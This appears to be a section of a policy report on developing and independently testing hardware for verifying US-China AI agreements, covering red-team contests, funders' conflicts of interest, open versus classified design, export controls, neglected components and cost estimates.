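Other hardware contests are smaller tests of skill. In the 2026 contest at IEEE HOST, a hardware-security conference, attackers had a week to hide malicious changes in small circuits using language models, and defenders then had a week to find them. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* was for teams of up to four students, with prizes such as a starter kit for attacking chips. It is unclear how well the defenders did at HOST or how many teams entered either contest. These events could help a verification project find recruits, but surviving one would be little evidence that a device is secure.

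The closest thing to a contest for AI verification comes from Hausenloy and Li. Cankaya describes their demonstration of an inspector based on the language model Claude. The inspector uses measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to infer whether a chip is training or running a model and how large the model is. It also reports its confidence and the signals it used. Cankaya links to a website called Verifier Challenge, but it is unclear whether anyone has entered a challenge there or what the outcome was.

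A contest built around this inspector could be cheap to run, because entrants might need only recordings. It would test the inspector's judgement, but not whether an operator could forge the measurements it relies on. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's counters, or an external probe that the auditor owns. Either would need its own physical test.

It makes sense for a verification developer to use all three formats at different times. An open contest on recordings or published software could find basic mistakes before the hardware is finished. A few vetted teams could then attack copies of the prototype, and a dedicated team could spend a year on the complete pilot. Similarly, Longview's ideal applicant was an experienced team that would run its own attacks and several contests.

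### Who can pay without buying the result

The company that builds a prototype is the obvious customer for a security test, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026 and has fifteen staff. It is unclear whether any of this money supports the European testbed. Lucid's commitment to publish has some value because a public failure could cost it sales, but the commitment would be more valuable if Lucid could not end the test early.

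Philanthropic donors have a weaker conflict of interest because they don't sell the device, but they may have paid for its development and recommended it to others. Longview's call covered both building and attacking mechanisms, and the field has so few donors that builder and attacker may easily depend on the same donor. A government could pay more, but might prefer to keep a serious flaw secret and use it against a rival. Chipmakers could provide documents and spare hardware, but they would be paying for criticism of their own products.

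No funder is completely neutral, so the rules on funding matter more than finding a neutral funder. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI models, accepts donations from AI laboratories but discloses all its donors. Sponsors get no privileged access to its hidden test questions. It also promises not to withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request.

Hardware testers could adopt nearly the same policy, with the attack plan in place of the hidden questions. They would need an exception for dangerous details, which they might withhold until the builder had fixed the flaw, but they could publish immediately that the device had failed. A deadline set before testing would stop the builder from using repairs to delay the details indefinitely.

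A funder should set aside the testers' whole fee at the start, so that nobody can cut it after an embarrassing discovery. A bonus for each flaw rewards effort but could lead testers to look for many small bugs instead of one that takes a year to find. A salary with a large bonus for defeating the device's stated security claim without being detected would probably work better. The testers should not own shares in the builder or expect a contract to repair the device.

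In the longer term, a permanent body could do the testing. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes a shared organisation for AI verification, modelled on the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Such an organisation could give the field common measurements and perhaps a common description of the attacker, which academic researchers lack. But governments would have to agree to set it up, and a developer with a prototype can't wait for that.

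Funders can also make it easier to admit failure. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, approved *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project by a researcher who had built a detector and then disclosed that a cheater could feed it false readings. The new project replaces those readings with measurements from separate hardware. A donor who pays for a test could set aside money at the start for repairs and a second attack. Otherwise, a small company that expects a bad report to end its funding has a good reason to choose weak attackers.

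## Choosing between open, classified and joint international development

Before hiring people to try to break the design, a developer has to decide who may see it. An open project publishes the design, a classified project shows it only to people with security clearances, and a joint project has engineers from rival countries work on it together.

The choice matters most when one country's device has to go into another country's data centre. Suppose American engineers design a monitor that fingerprints the traffic leaving a data centre, and a treaty requires China to allow it in a Chinese one. China would worry that the monitor might leak information, and the United States would worry that China might tamper with it. A Chinese-designed monitor in an American data centre would raise the same fears with the countries swapped.

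### The argument for open work

1. A government will admit a rival's device only if its own experts can examine how it works.
2. When more outsiders look for flaws, the developers can fix more of them before installation.
3. The operator will learn the design anyway, so publishing it gives away little.
4. Developers should therefore publish the design.

The first premise is the strongest. If the United States published its monitor's design, Chinese experts could simulate the monitor, look for places to hide a message, and build a copy to attack. They could start years before a treaty and without American permission. American experts could do the same with a published Chinese design.

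Publishing a design helps expose its flaws only if outsiders examine it. Aarne and Petrie point out that open security projects usually have limited resources, though governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. So few academics work in this field that the most careful readers of a new design might be intelligence agencies, which have no duty to report what they find. Donors who fund an open design should also fund reviews of it.

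The third premise holds for the operator but not for everyone else. A criminal group trying to steal models through the monitor would save time by reading the plans. Still, a monitor that is safe only while its design stays secret would be a poor choice for a treaty.

Even a fully published design can hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that many cryptographers suspect the US National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening. The US standards agency published it in 2006 with two fixed values whose origin it did not explain. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret that let them predict the generator's output. Outsiders could not tell from the published design whether such a secret existed.

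Designers should therefore give the reason for every design choice in an open monitor. Where a choice is arbitrary, they could make it by combining random numbers from the two governments, as the gateway device does.

Publishing a design also doesn't guarantee that the delivered monitor matches it. China might study the American design for a year and then receive a monitor with one altered chip. To guard against this, China would have to dismantle randomly chosen units, as warhead inspectors do, or make the monitors itself, in which case the Americans would need to inspect them.

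### What secret knowledge adds

The case for classified work starts from the attackers:

1. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories know of attacks that nobody has published.
2. A state that wanted to cheat might use them.
3. The agencies will describe them only to people with clearances.
4. Some of the work therefore has to happen in secret.

History supports the first premise. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on an encryption standard called DES. The designers didn't fully explain how they had chosen some of its internal tables, and critics suspected a back door. Around 1990, academic cryptographers published a powerful new kind of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, had kept it secret. (The standard's short key, another source of suspicion, really was a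 weakness.)

Secret knowledge made the tables stronger, but keeping it secret made them look suspicious for well over a decade. An outsider in 1980 had no good way to tell whether an unexplained choice was honest. A Chinese expert would have the same problem with a classified American monitor and would probably advise against installing it. American officials would probably be just as unwilling to allow a sealed device from a Chinese intelligence agency into one of OpenAI's data centres. Anyone proposing a device for a rival's data centre could usefully ask whether their own government would accept the same device from that rival.

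A narrow exception may be a monitor that sends out only hashes, all of which the operator recalculates. Its internal design matters less, though the operator would still have to rule out a hidden radio, perhaps by shielding the room. The exception wouldn't apply to a flexHEG's guarantee processor, which can control what the AI chip does.

The argument supports classified testing more strongly than classified design. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by the US standards agency could attack the designs once developers have worked them out. An agency could attack a published design in its own laboratory, using secret methods, and report only whether the attack succeeded. Chinese and American agencies could each do this, so neither government would have to trust the other's report.

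If an agency breaks the monitor, it has to ask for a repair without revealing the attack, and an unexplained request could raise the same suspicions as the unexplained changes to DES did. One solution is for the agency to name the vulnerable part, let the other side's engineers design the repair, and then attack the monitor again.

A government that finds a flaw in the monitor might not disclose it. If both countries use the same monitor, a flaw that lets one operator cheat probably lets the other cheat too. A government that joined the treaty because it feared its rival would cheat should want the flaw fixed, but one that joined hoping to cheat would keep quiet. Each side's tests therefore mainly reassure the side that runs them.

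### Designing one device together

The argument for joint work is about catching sabotage early:

1. Planting a subtle weakness usually means making a design choice that has no good honest reason.
2. Engineers from the rival country can ask for the reason before the choice is final.
3. Both governments will let their engineers share what the work requires.
4. A joint design would therefore be harder to sabotage and easier for both sides to trust.

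Aarne and Petrie make the first two points. In the Dual_EC case, for example, a foreign engineer on the design team could have asked where the two values came from and insisted on new ones. Aarne and Petrie think a new joint design may be especially necessary for the enclosure, because physical protections are much harder to prove correct than software or a processor's logic.

In the test case, both countries' data centres would use the same monitor, and each government would have staff who understood the reasons for its design. It would be the easiest of the three monitors to accept, if the two governments could agree to build it.

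That depends on the third premise, which is the weakest. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi's 2026 visit to the United States. It is unclear whether verification is on the agenda.

*Verification for International AI Governance* helps explain why even a friendly meeting might not lead to a joint project. Agreements to transfer knowledge, unlike agreements to pool resources, work only if the sender can tolerate misuse of that knowledge. Developing a monitor jointly would involve both transferring knowledge and pooling resources. Each government could easily check that the other had sent the promised money and engineers, but not what those engineers did with their new skills after they went home.

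Some of those skills have military uses. An enclosure that protects an AI chip is similar to one that stops an enemy from copying the electronics of a captured missile. An American official might allow joint work on a network tap made from ordinary optical parts but forbid it on an enclosure, even though the enclosure would benefit most from joint design.

Waiting for permission is also risky. Aarne and Petrie expect a new international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. Commercial security modules would be a weak basis for it. They usually offer too little protection against a state, and their makers may tie the security features so closely to the rest of a proprietary chip that other manufacturers can't copy them separately. If nobody has developed an open alternative by then, an agreement could depend on these modules for its first years.

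### Mixing the three

A programme can organise different parts of the work differently, and Aarne and Petrie recommend this for the components of a flexHEG. Applied to verification equipment in general, the arguments above suggest something like this:

| Part of the work | How to organise it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and the reasons behind it | Open, with comments from both countries | Neither side has to take the other's word |
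| Software and processor logic | Open | Experts can check a finished design, sometimes with a mathematical proof |
| Making the processors | Separately, in each bloc | A back door in one country's processor is not enough to defeat the device |
| Enclosure | Jointly, or each bloc encloses the other's chips | Nobody can prove that a physical barrier works |
| Attack tests | In secret, by each government | The testers can use unpublished attacks |
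| Choice of samples and inspection dates | In secret | An operator who knew them could prepare |

The Oxford report similarly lists transparent infrastructure with secret test content as a best practice for verification. Cryptography provides a precedent. The US standards agency chose the successor to the DES encryption standard in a public contest, which two Belgians won with a published design. The NSA examined the finalists and later approved the winner for protecting top-secret information. A monitor is a harder case because, unlike an algorithm, it could be sabotaged during manufacture.

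Aarne and Petrie describe a device that would let the two blocs manufacture separately. Everything passes through two processors, one made by each bloc to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Other countries could trust it too, as long as they didn't expect the two blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the redundancy might raise the security overhead from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that would be an extra $150 million.

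Locking devices whenever their two processors disagree could cost more than the second processor. If each processor made one mistake every ten years, 100,000 devices with two processors each would lock about 20,000 times a year. The flexHEG design's majority vote among three processors would avoid most of these stoppages, but unless a neutral country made the third processor, one bloc would supply two of the three and could outvote the other. For a treaty that only needs to detect cheating, recording the mismatch and letting the device keep running might be enough.

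Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. This seems logical but would make anything inside harder to cool.

Another arrangement would have an American and a Chinese company each make the enclosures for chips in the other's country. Each company would want its enclosures to be as strong as possible, because its rival would be trying to break in. The chips' owner could make a back door less useful by keeping the enclosure's maker from communicating with the chips. Aarne and Petrie don't think the arrangement would work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

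### American rules on papers and hardware

The main US rules, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, cover hardware but generally not a design that has been published for anyone to read and pass on. They also exempt fundamental research intended for publication, so an American university could usually discuss an unfinished open design with a Chinese university. It would lose the exemption if it let a sponsor veto publication. Published encryption code can mostly be shared freely as well, though developers must notify the government if it uses non-standard methods.

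The rules are much stricter for controlled technology that is still secret. If an American company shows it to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China. Designs made for weapons can come under the State Department's tougher rules, which matters for enclosures because defence agencies are likely customers. A company that hopes to work with Chinese engineers later should therefore be cautious about developing its enclosure on a defence contract.

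Publishing a design does not exempt devices built from it from export controls. An American company might not need a licence to send a simple network tap to an ordinary Chinese customer, but it needs one to send almost any product to Huawei, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Equipment for rerunning samples contains AI chips, and sending advanced American chips to China generally requires a licence. In May 2025 the department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break its rules, so an American team that wanted to practise rerunning work from a Chinese data centre might need official permission to use the same chips.

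A government that had signed a treaty could issue the licences itself. The rules are a bigger obstacle before a treaty, when a small company wants to test a monitor with Chinese partners and officials have little reason to help.

### China's October 2026 draft

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies under any circumstances and restricts the export of a much longer list, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025).

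The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases, academic papers or other means. A Chinese laboratory could therefore discuss a published monitor design with Americans, whichever country the design came from.

Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic Chinese export licence, approved almost as soon as the exporter applies. The same would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to work on international standards. These licences presumably help only with restricted technologies, since prohibited ones cannot leave China at all.

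Several details could affect verification work:

- **Chip packaging.** The draft restricts design technology for AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon in one package, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A Chinese chipmaker might need a licence to show American engineers where a tap could fit inside one.
- **Attack tools.** AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities are also on the restricted list. A Chinese red team might find it easier to report a flaw in a monitor than to share the program that found it.
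- **Neutral data centres.** The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not giving foreigners access to them through programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. If the neutral data centre in the Oxford plan were outside China, sending a restricted model there for checking could require a licence. Core technology from models trained on the state's most sensitive data would be prohibited. A sealed room inside the Chinese data centre would avoid the problem.

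The draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore ship a finished monitor to an American data centre more easily than it could share an unpublished design that used listed technology. But the American host would want the design first and would have little use for the monitor without it.

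The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, China's Ministry of Commerce requires companies to register the recipient and intended use before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, even if the deal was under way when the notice appeared. A Chinese engineer might hesitate to put an informal project with Americans on an official record, even though the rule doesn't ban transfers.

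A project should therefore have the least trouble with American and Chinese rules if it publishes its design and lets each country build its own copy. Neither American law nor the Chinese draft restricts published designs. American law still controls the hardware, while the Chinese draft would control some unpublished technology but not finished products.

### Finding partners in China

It is unclear who in China works on hardware for verifying AI agreements, but some Chinese researchers have relevant skills. In 2021 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published Penglai, a trusted execution environment for processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the development of XiangShan, an open-source RISC-V processor. OpenTitan also uses RISC-V, so a guarantee processor made in China could probably share much of its software with one made elsewhere.

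Chinese and Western scientists have discussed verification at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings organised by the Safe AI Forum. In Venice in September 2024 they called for research into ways for states to verify claims about AI safety, and proposed dedicated funds for it. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for global limits on AI that countries could verify. Both meetings produced statements rather than designs. American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement.

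The best-known treaty designs have had little formal Chinese involvement. *Verification for International AI Governance* has 27 authors, including one who works at the Safe AI Forum, but none lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. The designs may therefore rest on wrong guesses about what Chinese officials would accept.

A donor could test those guesses without waiting for the governments. One team in each country could build the small gateway demonstration from the same published specification, using locally bought parts, and publish the results. Each team would then build a copy of the other's version and attack it. Only published documents would need to cross the border. With four engineers per team working for six months, at $200,000 per engineer per year, labour would cost about $800,000. The Chinese team's objections to the specification might be more useful than its prototype,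 especially if it refused to build some part without a better explanation.

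## Finding the work that no one funds

A donor looking for neglected work won't find it in grant announcements, which list only projects that already have a team. It is more reliable to start from what a complete system would need:

1. List the parts, working from the claims a verifier has to check. A list based on current hardware projects would hardly mention hidden clusters, although their absence is one of Baker and colleagues' four claims.
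2. Find the best public evidence for each part and place it on the five-stage scale, which runs from written design to production.
3. Name a team that works on the part and someone who pays for it. General support for an institute counts only if the institute is visibly doing this work.
4. Where the team or the funder is missing, find out why.
5. Estimate what the rest of the system would be worth without that part.

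In early December 2026, the first three steps give this result:

| Part | Most advanced public stage | Team | Known funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Production, as part of a maintenance tool | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Attestation by the chip | Production, for cloud customers | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Recognising work from power use | Laboratory prototype | Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson | Pivotal Research (for Gargiulo) |
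| Network taps | Laboratory prototype | Amodo, Ulyssean | Tallinn and Borgeson (for Amodo) |
| Traffic limits | Laboratory prototype | Amodo | Tallinn and Borgeson |
| Memory wipes | Laboratory prototype | Amodo | Tallinn and Borgeson |
| Recomputation | Laboratory prototype | Amodo, Cankaya | Tallinn and Borgeson (for Amodo) |
| Secure enclosure | Written design | TamperSec | Tallinn and Borgeson |
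| Guarantee processor | Written design | EMPTY: designers but no known builder | ARIA, for the design study |
| Sealed evaluation environment | Written design | MIRI, for the design only | MIRI's general donors |
| Independent attack on a whole system | Written design | Lucid and its host institute | Unclear |
| Proof of correct installation | A few requirements | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Detecting hidden changes in chips | Tools made for other purposes | Amida | US Navy |
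| Finding undeclared data centres | Public tracking of large sites | Epoch AI | Unclear |
| Handling false alarms | A few requirements | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Manufacture at scale | Nothing beyond ordinary network taps | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Trained inspectors | Nothing | EMPTY | EMPTY |

Amodo is the main team in four rows, so the field would lose a lot if the company moved to other work. Its known donors come from the 2024 flexHEG round, and it is unclear how much of its current work they fund.

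Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's newest project, a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. The company calls it a pilot, but it would need a host outside the company and real workloads to count as one on the five-stage scale.

### Amodo's status report

Amodo has also assessed the field in its *Verification SitRep*, which tracks the parts needed to check a data centre's work by recomputation. Lucid Computing reports some of the grades:

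| Part | Grade |
|---|---|
| Security of the recomputation servers | Not on track |
| Verification reporting | Not on track |
| Assurance that taps are installed correctly | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started |

Lucid summarises the rest by saying that the algorithms have progressed significantly, but almost everything else needed for a deployed system has not.

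Amodo's method is unclear. "On track" implies a deadline, and a part that is on track for 2030 might be far too late for 2028. The grades also measure something different from the five stages, since a good laboratory prototype can still be behind schedule.

Both companies have an interest in the result. Amodo could win contracts to fill the gaps, and Lucid uses the grades to explain why its testbed matters. But Amodo is building a recomputation system, so low grades for server security and installation don't make its own work look good. The low grades also fit the public evidence, which includes many experiments on taps and wipes but nothing comparable on installation.

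Lucid's plan is a lot for a company of fifteen people. Lucid wants to move important parts from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed" within 18 months. This includes quickly building complete proofs of concept for recomputation, which its partners would then attack.

### Why a row is empty

Sometimes qualified people would do the work if someone paid them. One sign is that they can already describe the next experiment. For memory wipes, Amodo lists several next steps, including wiping only part of a system and using the GPU to generate the data for the disks. A modest grant could pay for either.

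In other cases the money is available but no capable team wants it. Longview Philanthropy was willing to consider granting $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation to build flexHEGs, but none has appeared in public. Longview may have received no strong application, or it may have changed its mind. If the problem is a lack of people, a larger grant will mostly raise the salaries of the few engineers already in the field.

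A government may be doing the work in secret. A donor can't confirm this but can ask whether an intelligence agency would want the result for its own purposes and whether a public version would still be useful.

To find out inexpensively whether a project lacks money or people, a donor can describe the job to five or six suitable engineers and ask whether they would take it and when they could start. If most would take it, the donor should write a grant. If they all decline, their reasons are more useful than another call for proposals.

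### Hidden changes in chips

The US Navy already pays for work on hidden weaknesses in chips. Navy SBIR (2024), a profile from its research programme for small businesses, describes software from Amida Technology Solutions that looks for vulnerabilities in custom chips during their design, testing, production and use. IARPA also funds work in this area through its RAVEN programme, on imaging finished chips.

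These tools are poorly suited to treaty inspections. The Navy can ask its suppliers for design files, but an inspector would have only a finished chip from a rival country and perhaps a published design that the chip may not match.

Intelligence agencies probably know more about finding hidden changes to chips than they publish. An agency that can find them has good reason to keep its methods secret, because an adversary who knew the methods would also learn which changes the agency misses. Detection research is a weak candidate for a donor with a few million dollars. The money would probably do more if spent on designs that tolerate a sabotaged chip, such as the gateway whose rival processors check each other.

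### Installation and supply chains

Cankaya expects that someone who cannot break a correctly installed system may instead attack the supply chain or the construction work, or replace devices after installation. A full design would therefore have to protect every stage of a device's life. Cankaya's working paper lists what to watch but leaves the rest of this work for later.

The list separates constant monitoring from occasional inspection. Guards or sensors would monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the taps' cables, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would check a sample of the optical parts and confirm who made each device.

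A rough calculation suggests that the inspections are manageable. A data centre with 100,000 chips might have 12,500 servers with ten cables each, or 125,000 cables. If checking each cable takes five minutes, checking them all would take more than 10,000 hours. But if a cheater has routed 100 cables around the taps, checking a random 3,000 of the 125,000 would take only 250 hours and give a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

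This assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of cables and that nobody moves a cable afterwards. Both assumptions need testing, but no one is known to have done it. Lucid plans to publish installation documents at the end of its project, but two servers won't reveal much about a building with thousands.

Data-centre technicians trace cables every day and arms inspectors are used to hosts who hide things, so the skills exist. The most likely explanation for this gap is that nobody has offered to pay for the work. In a simple first test, one team could secretly bypass some taps in a rented server room while another tries to find them.

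### Undeclared data centres

Several groups look for large data centres in public data, but they mostly study sites whose owners are not hiding them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements and official timelines did not always match what was visible at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. It also found no public baseline of what satellite images can and cannot show.

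After finding a data center, an inspector still has to work out how much computing it can do. *AI data centers updates* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000, a fall of 45 per cent, while its estimate of the site's power use fell by only 1 per cent. Epoch had revised its view of which chips were inside, and the chips in question differ greatly in how much computing they do per watt. An inspector who relied on power could have been wrong about the computing by nearly half, even with an almost exact figure for the electricity.

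A secret site would be harder still, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database uses building permits as well as satellite images, and a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to publish an accurate permit.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much AI computing power a state could hide. A comment listing further work on *Plan A*, the group's proposal for a US-China deal, quotes the result. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (80 per cent confidence interval). That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count.

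Even the low figure could matter. AI Futures Project guesses that cutting research computing tenfold would slow a rapid AI takeoff only about sixfold, so a hidden project would slow down less than its small size suggests. The group's members disagreed about covert projects, and it thinks the analysis could be much improved. It was also considering prizes for follow-up research.

Hardware developers mostly leave the problem of hidden data centres to others. In a reply to a reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of MIRI's design, Cankaya called hidden data centres very important but outside the design's scope. That is a reasonable way to keep an engineering project focused, but a donor could fund every device in the table and cheaters could still use a hidden data centre, which is their easiest route.

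American and Chinese intelligence agencies are almost certainly looking at each other's data centres. A public project would still be useful, because an agency may refuse to show its evidence to other countries, and Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs. A donor could pay several groups to estimate the number of chips at sites whose owners have agreed to reveal the true figure afterwards. The errors in their estimates would provide the missing baseline, at least for undisguised sites.

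### False alarms, factories and staff

Handling false alarms may be the cheapest gap to start filling. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure for disclosing more and more information until both sides accept that an anomaly came from an error or from cheating. The working paper leaves the design of this procedure as an open question for readers.

One approach is to filter out the harmless mismatches first. Suppose a data centre produces 100 mismatches a day. If rerunning the job on another machine explains nine out of ten, ten remain. If maintenance records explain nine of those, inspectors have one case a day to investigate. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a cooperative data centre could measure them now, before there is a treaty or even a finished device. The work would suit reliability engineers and former arms-control negotiators, so it seems more likely to be undone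 for lack of money or of anyone in charge than for lack of skill.

Cankaya thinks suppliers could provide the parts for network taps in large numbers, but this is much less clear for enclosures or for taps on copper cables. If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips needed one device for every eight chips, manufacturers would have to make about 2.5 million devices. A factory making 1,000 a day would take almost seven years to produce them. Finishing in six months would require about 14,000 a day.

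No sensible company would build that factory for a design that attackers haven't tested. The row should probably stay empty for now, apart from a small study of which parts take longest to deliver and whether both countries could make them.

The shortage of people affects the work in all the other rows. Cankaya's *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated in Berkeley. About 40 people attended, including staff from TamperSec. Cankaya concluded that a lack of talent, funding and coordination was holding the field back. He asks for specialists in reprogrammable chips, optical components and high-frequency trading hardware, among others, and says that one person with the right skills could make a noticeable difference.

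The gap was largest in China, where the workshop's participants thought a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". There has been some progress on policy, since Shih and colleagues include both Chinese and Western researchers. But their paper covers precedents and possible forms of cooperation, and a donor who wants a Chinese engineering team would probably still have to help create one.

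### Known spending and estimated need

Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing flexHEGs would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is the closest thing the field has to a published budget. Known grants and recommendations for flexHEGs in 2024 came to about $5 million, or 5 to 50 per cent of the estimate. Lucid's investors have added $13 million, though the company also has commercial products to develop. Longview's awards would raise the total by an unknown amount.

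The shortage is probably larger than the comparison suggests. The estimate covers only one design and leaves out the search for hidden data centres, and some of the $5 million may have paid for work that was never made public.

Four of the neglected projects could start for much less. At $200,000 per person per year, the labour would cost:

| Project | People and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Installation tests | 5 people for two years | $2 million |
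| Blind test of data-centre estimates | 4 people for one year | $0.8 million |
| Causes and handling of false alarms | 3 people for one year | $0.6 million |
| Study of parts and manufacturing | 3 people for one year | $0.6 million |

The total is $4 million, about the size of the 2024 flexHEG round. This estimate relies on guesses about staffing and excludes equipment, but it suggests that a single medium-sized donor could fund teams for most of the empty rows.

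Public money could also help. ARIA (2026) plans a new experimental rack every six months at its Scaling Inference Lab, so a verification team could regularly propose adding a tap or a sealed tray.

Installing verification equipment everywhere would be far too expensive for philanthropy. At $30,000 each, 20.2 million chips cost about $606 billion. Cankaya's ideal ceiling of 1 per cent of that cost would allow $6 billion for verification, and the upper limit of 10 per cent would allow $61 billion. Only governments and the chips' owners could pay that, and they would pay only after an agreement.

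### Before or after a treaty is in prospect

The argument for waiting begins with the state of diplomacy. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The two governments could warn each other about accidents through such a system without putting any equipment in each other's data centres.

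Early work can also go out of date. A tap for today's links may not fit the next generation of chips, and negotiators may choose a rule that the device cannot check. Even a finished system might not bring a treaty closer. The Berkeley participants disagreed about how much it would change leaders' decisions. One argument that it would have little effect was that governments currently think the rewards of faster AI outweigh the risks.

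The case for starting now is based on lead times. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, while Petrie and Aarne expected a successful flexHEG project to take two to four years. If a government waited for a crisis, the chips would already be installed before the monitors were finished.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not a specialist, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With verification tools, the data centres could run again. A treaty would therefore cost less if these tools were closer to ready, which might also make it more likely. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly argues that early investment would lower later costs and affect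 which agreements are possible.

A rough calculation shows how much this could be worth. If $606 billion of chips last four years, they lose about $150 billion of value a year, whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a treaty that shuts them all down, and a 10 per cent chance that development work now would end the shutdown a year sooner. The expected saving is about $150 million, more than the top of Petrie and Aarne's range. A partial shutdown would reduce the saving, and a sceptic could fairly choose smaller probabilities. But a few million dollars of preparation would look worthwhile even if the chance of a treaty were quite low.

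The nuclear history that Amodo Design cites only partly supports this argument. The United States began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear tests, in 1959, and launched its first satellites in October 1963, within days of a test-ban treaty taking effect. The technology arrived on time, but talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so Vela's sponsors already had a treaty in prospect.

Amodo's other example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to verify compliance.

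Some of the work would be useful without a treaty. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that people need trustworthy ways to check AI systems before adopting them widely, and that current hardware and software don't provide these without sacrificing privacy. Cankaya suggests that an AI company could use verification to show customers that it is running the model they paid for. Commercial demand may fund attestation and recomputation, but it is unlikely to fund a search for secret data centres.

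The objection to early spending applies mainly to factories and large stocks of equipment, which depend on a final design and could become obsolete before they are used. It is a weak argument against training people, measuring false alarms, and testing how well inspectors find hidden cables or estimate the contents of a building. That work is cheap, takes years to build up, and would be useful under almost any rule the negotiators chose. A donor could fund it now and leave large-scale manufacture to governments, which would have reason to start paying once a complete system had survived an independent attack and the two countries had begun to discuss inspections.
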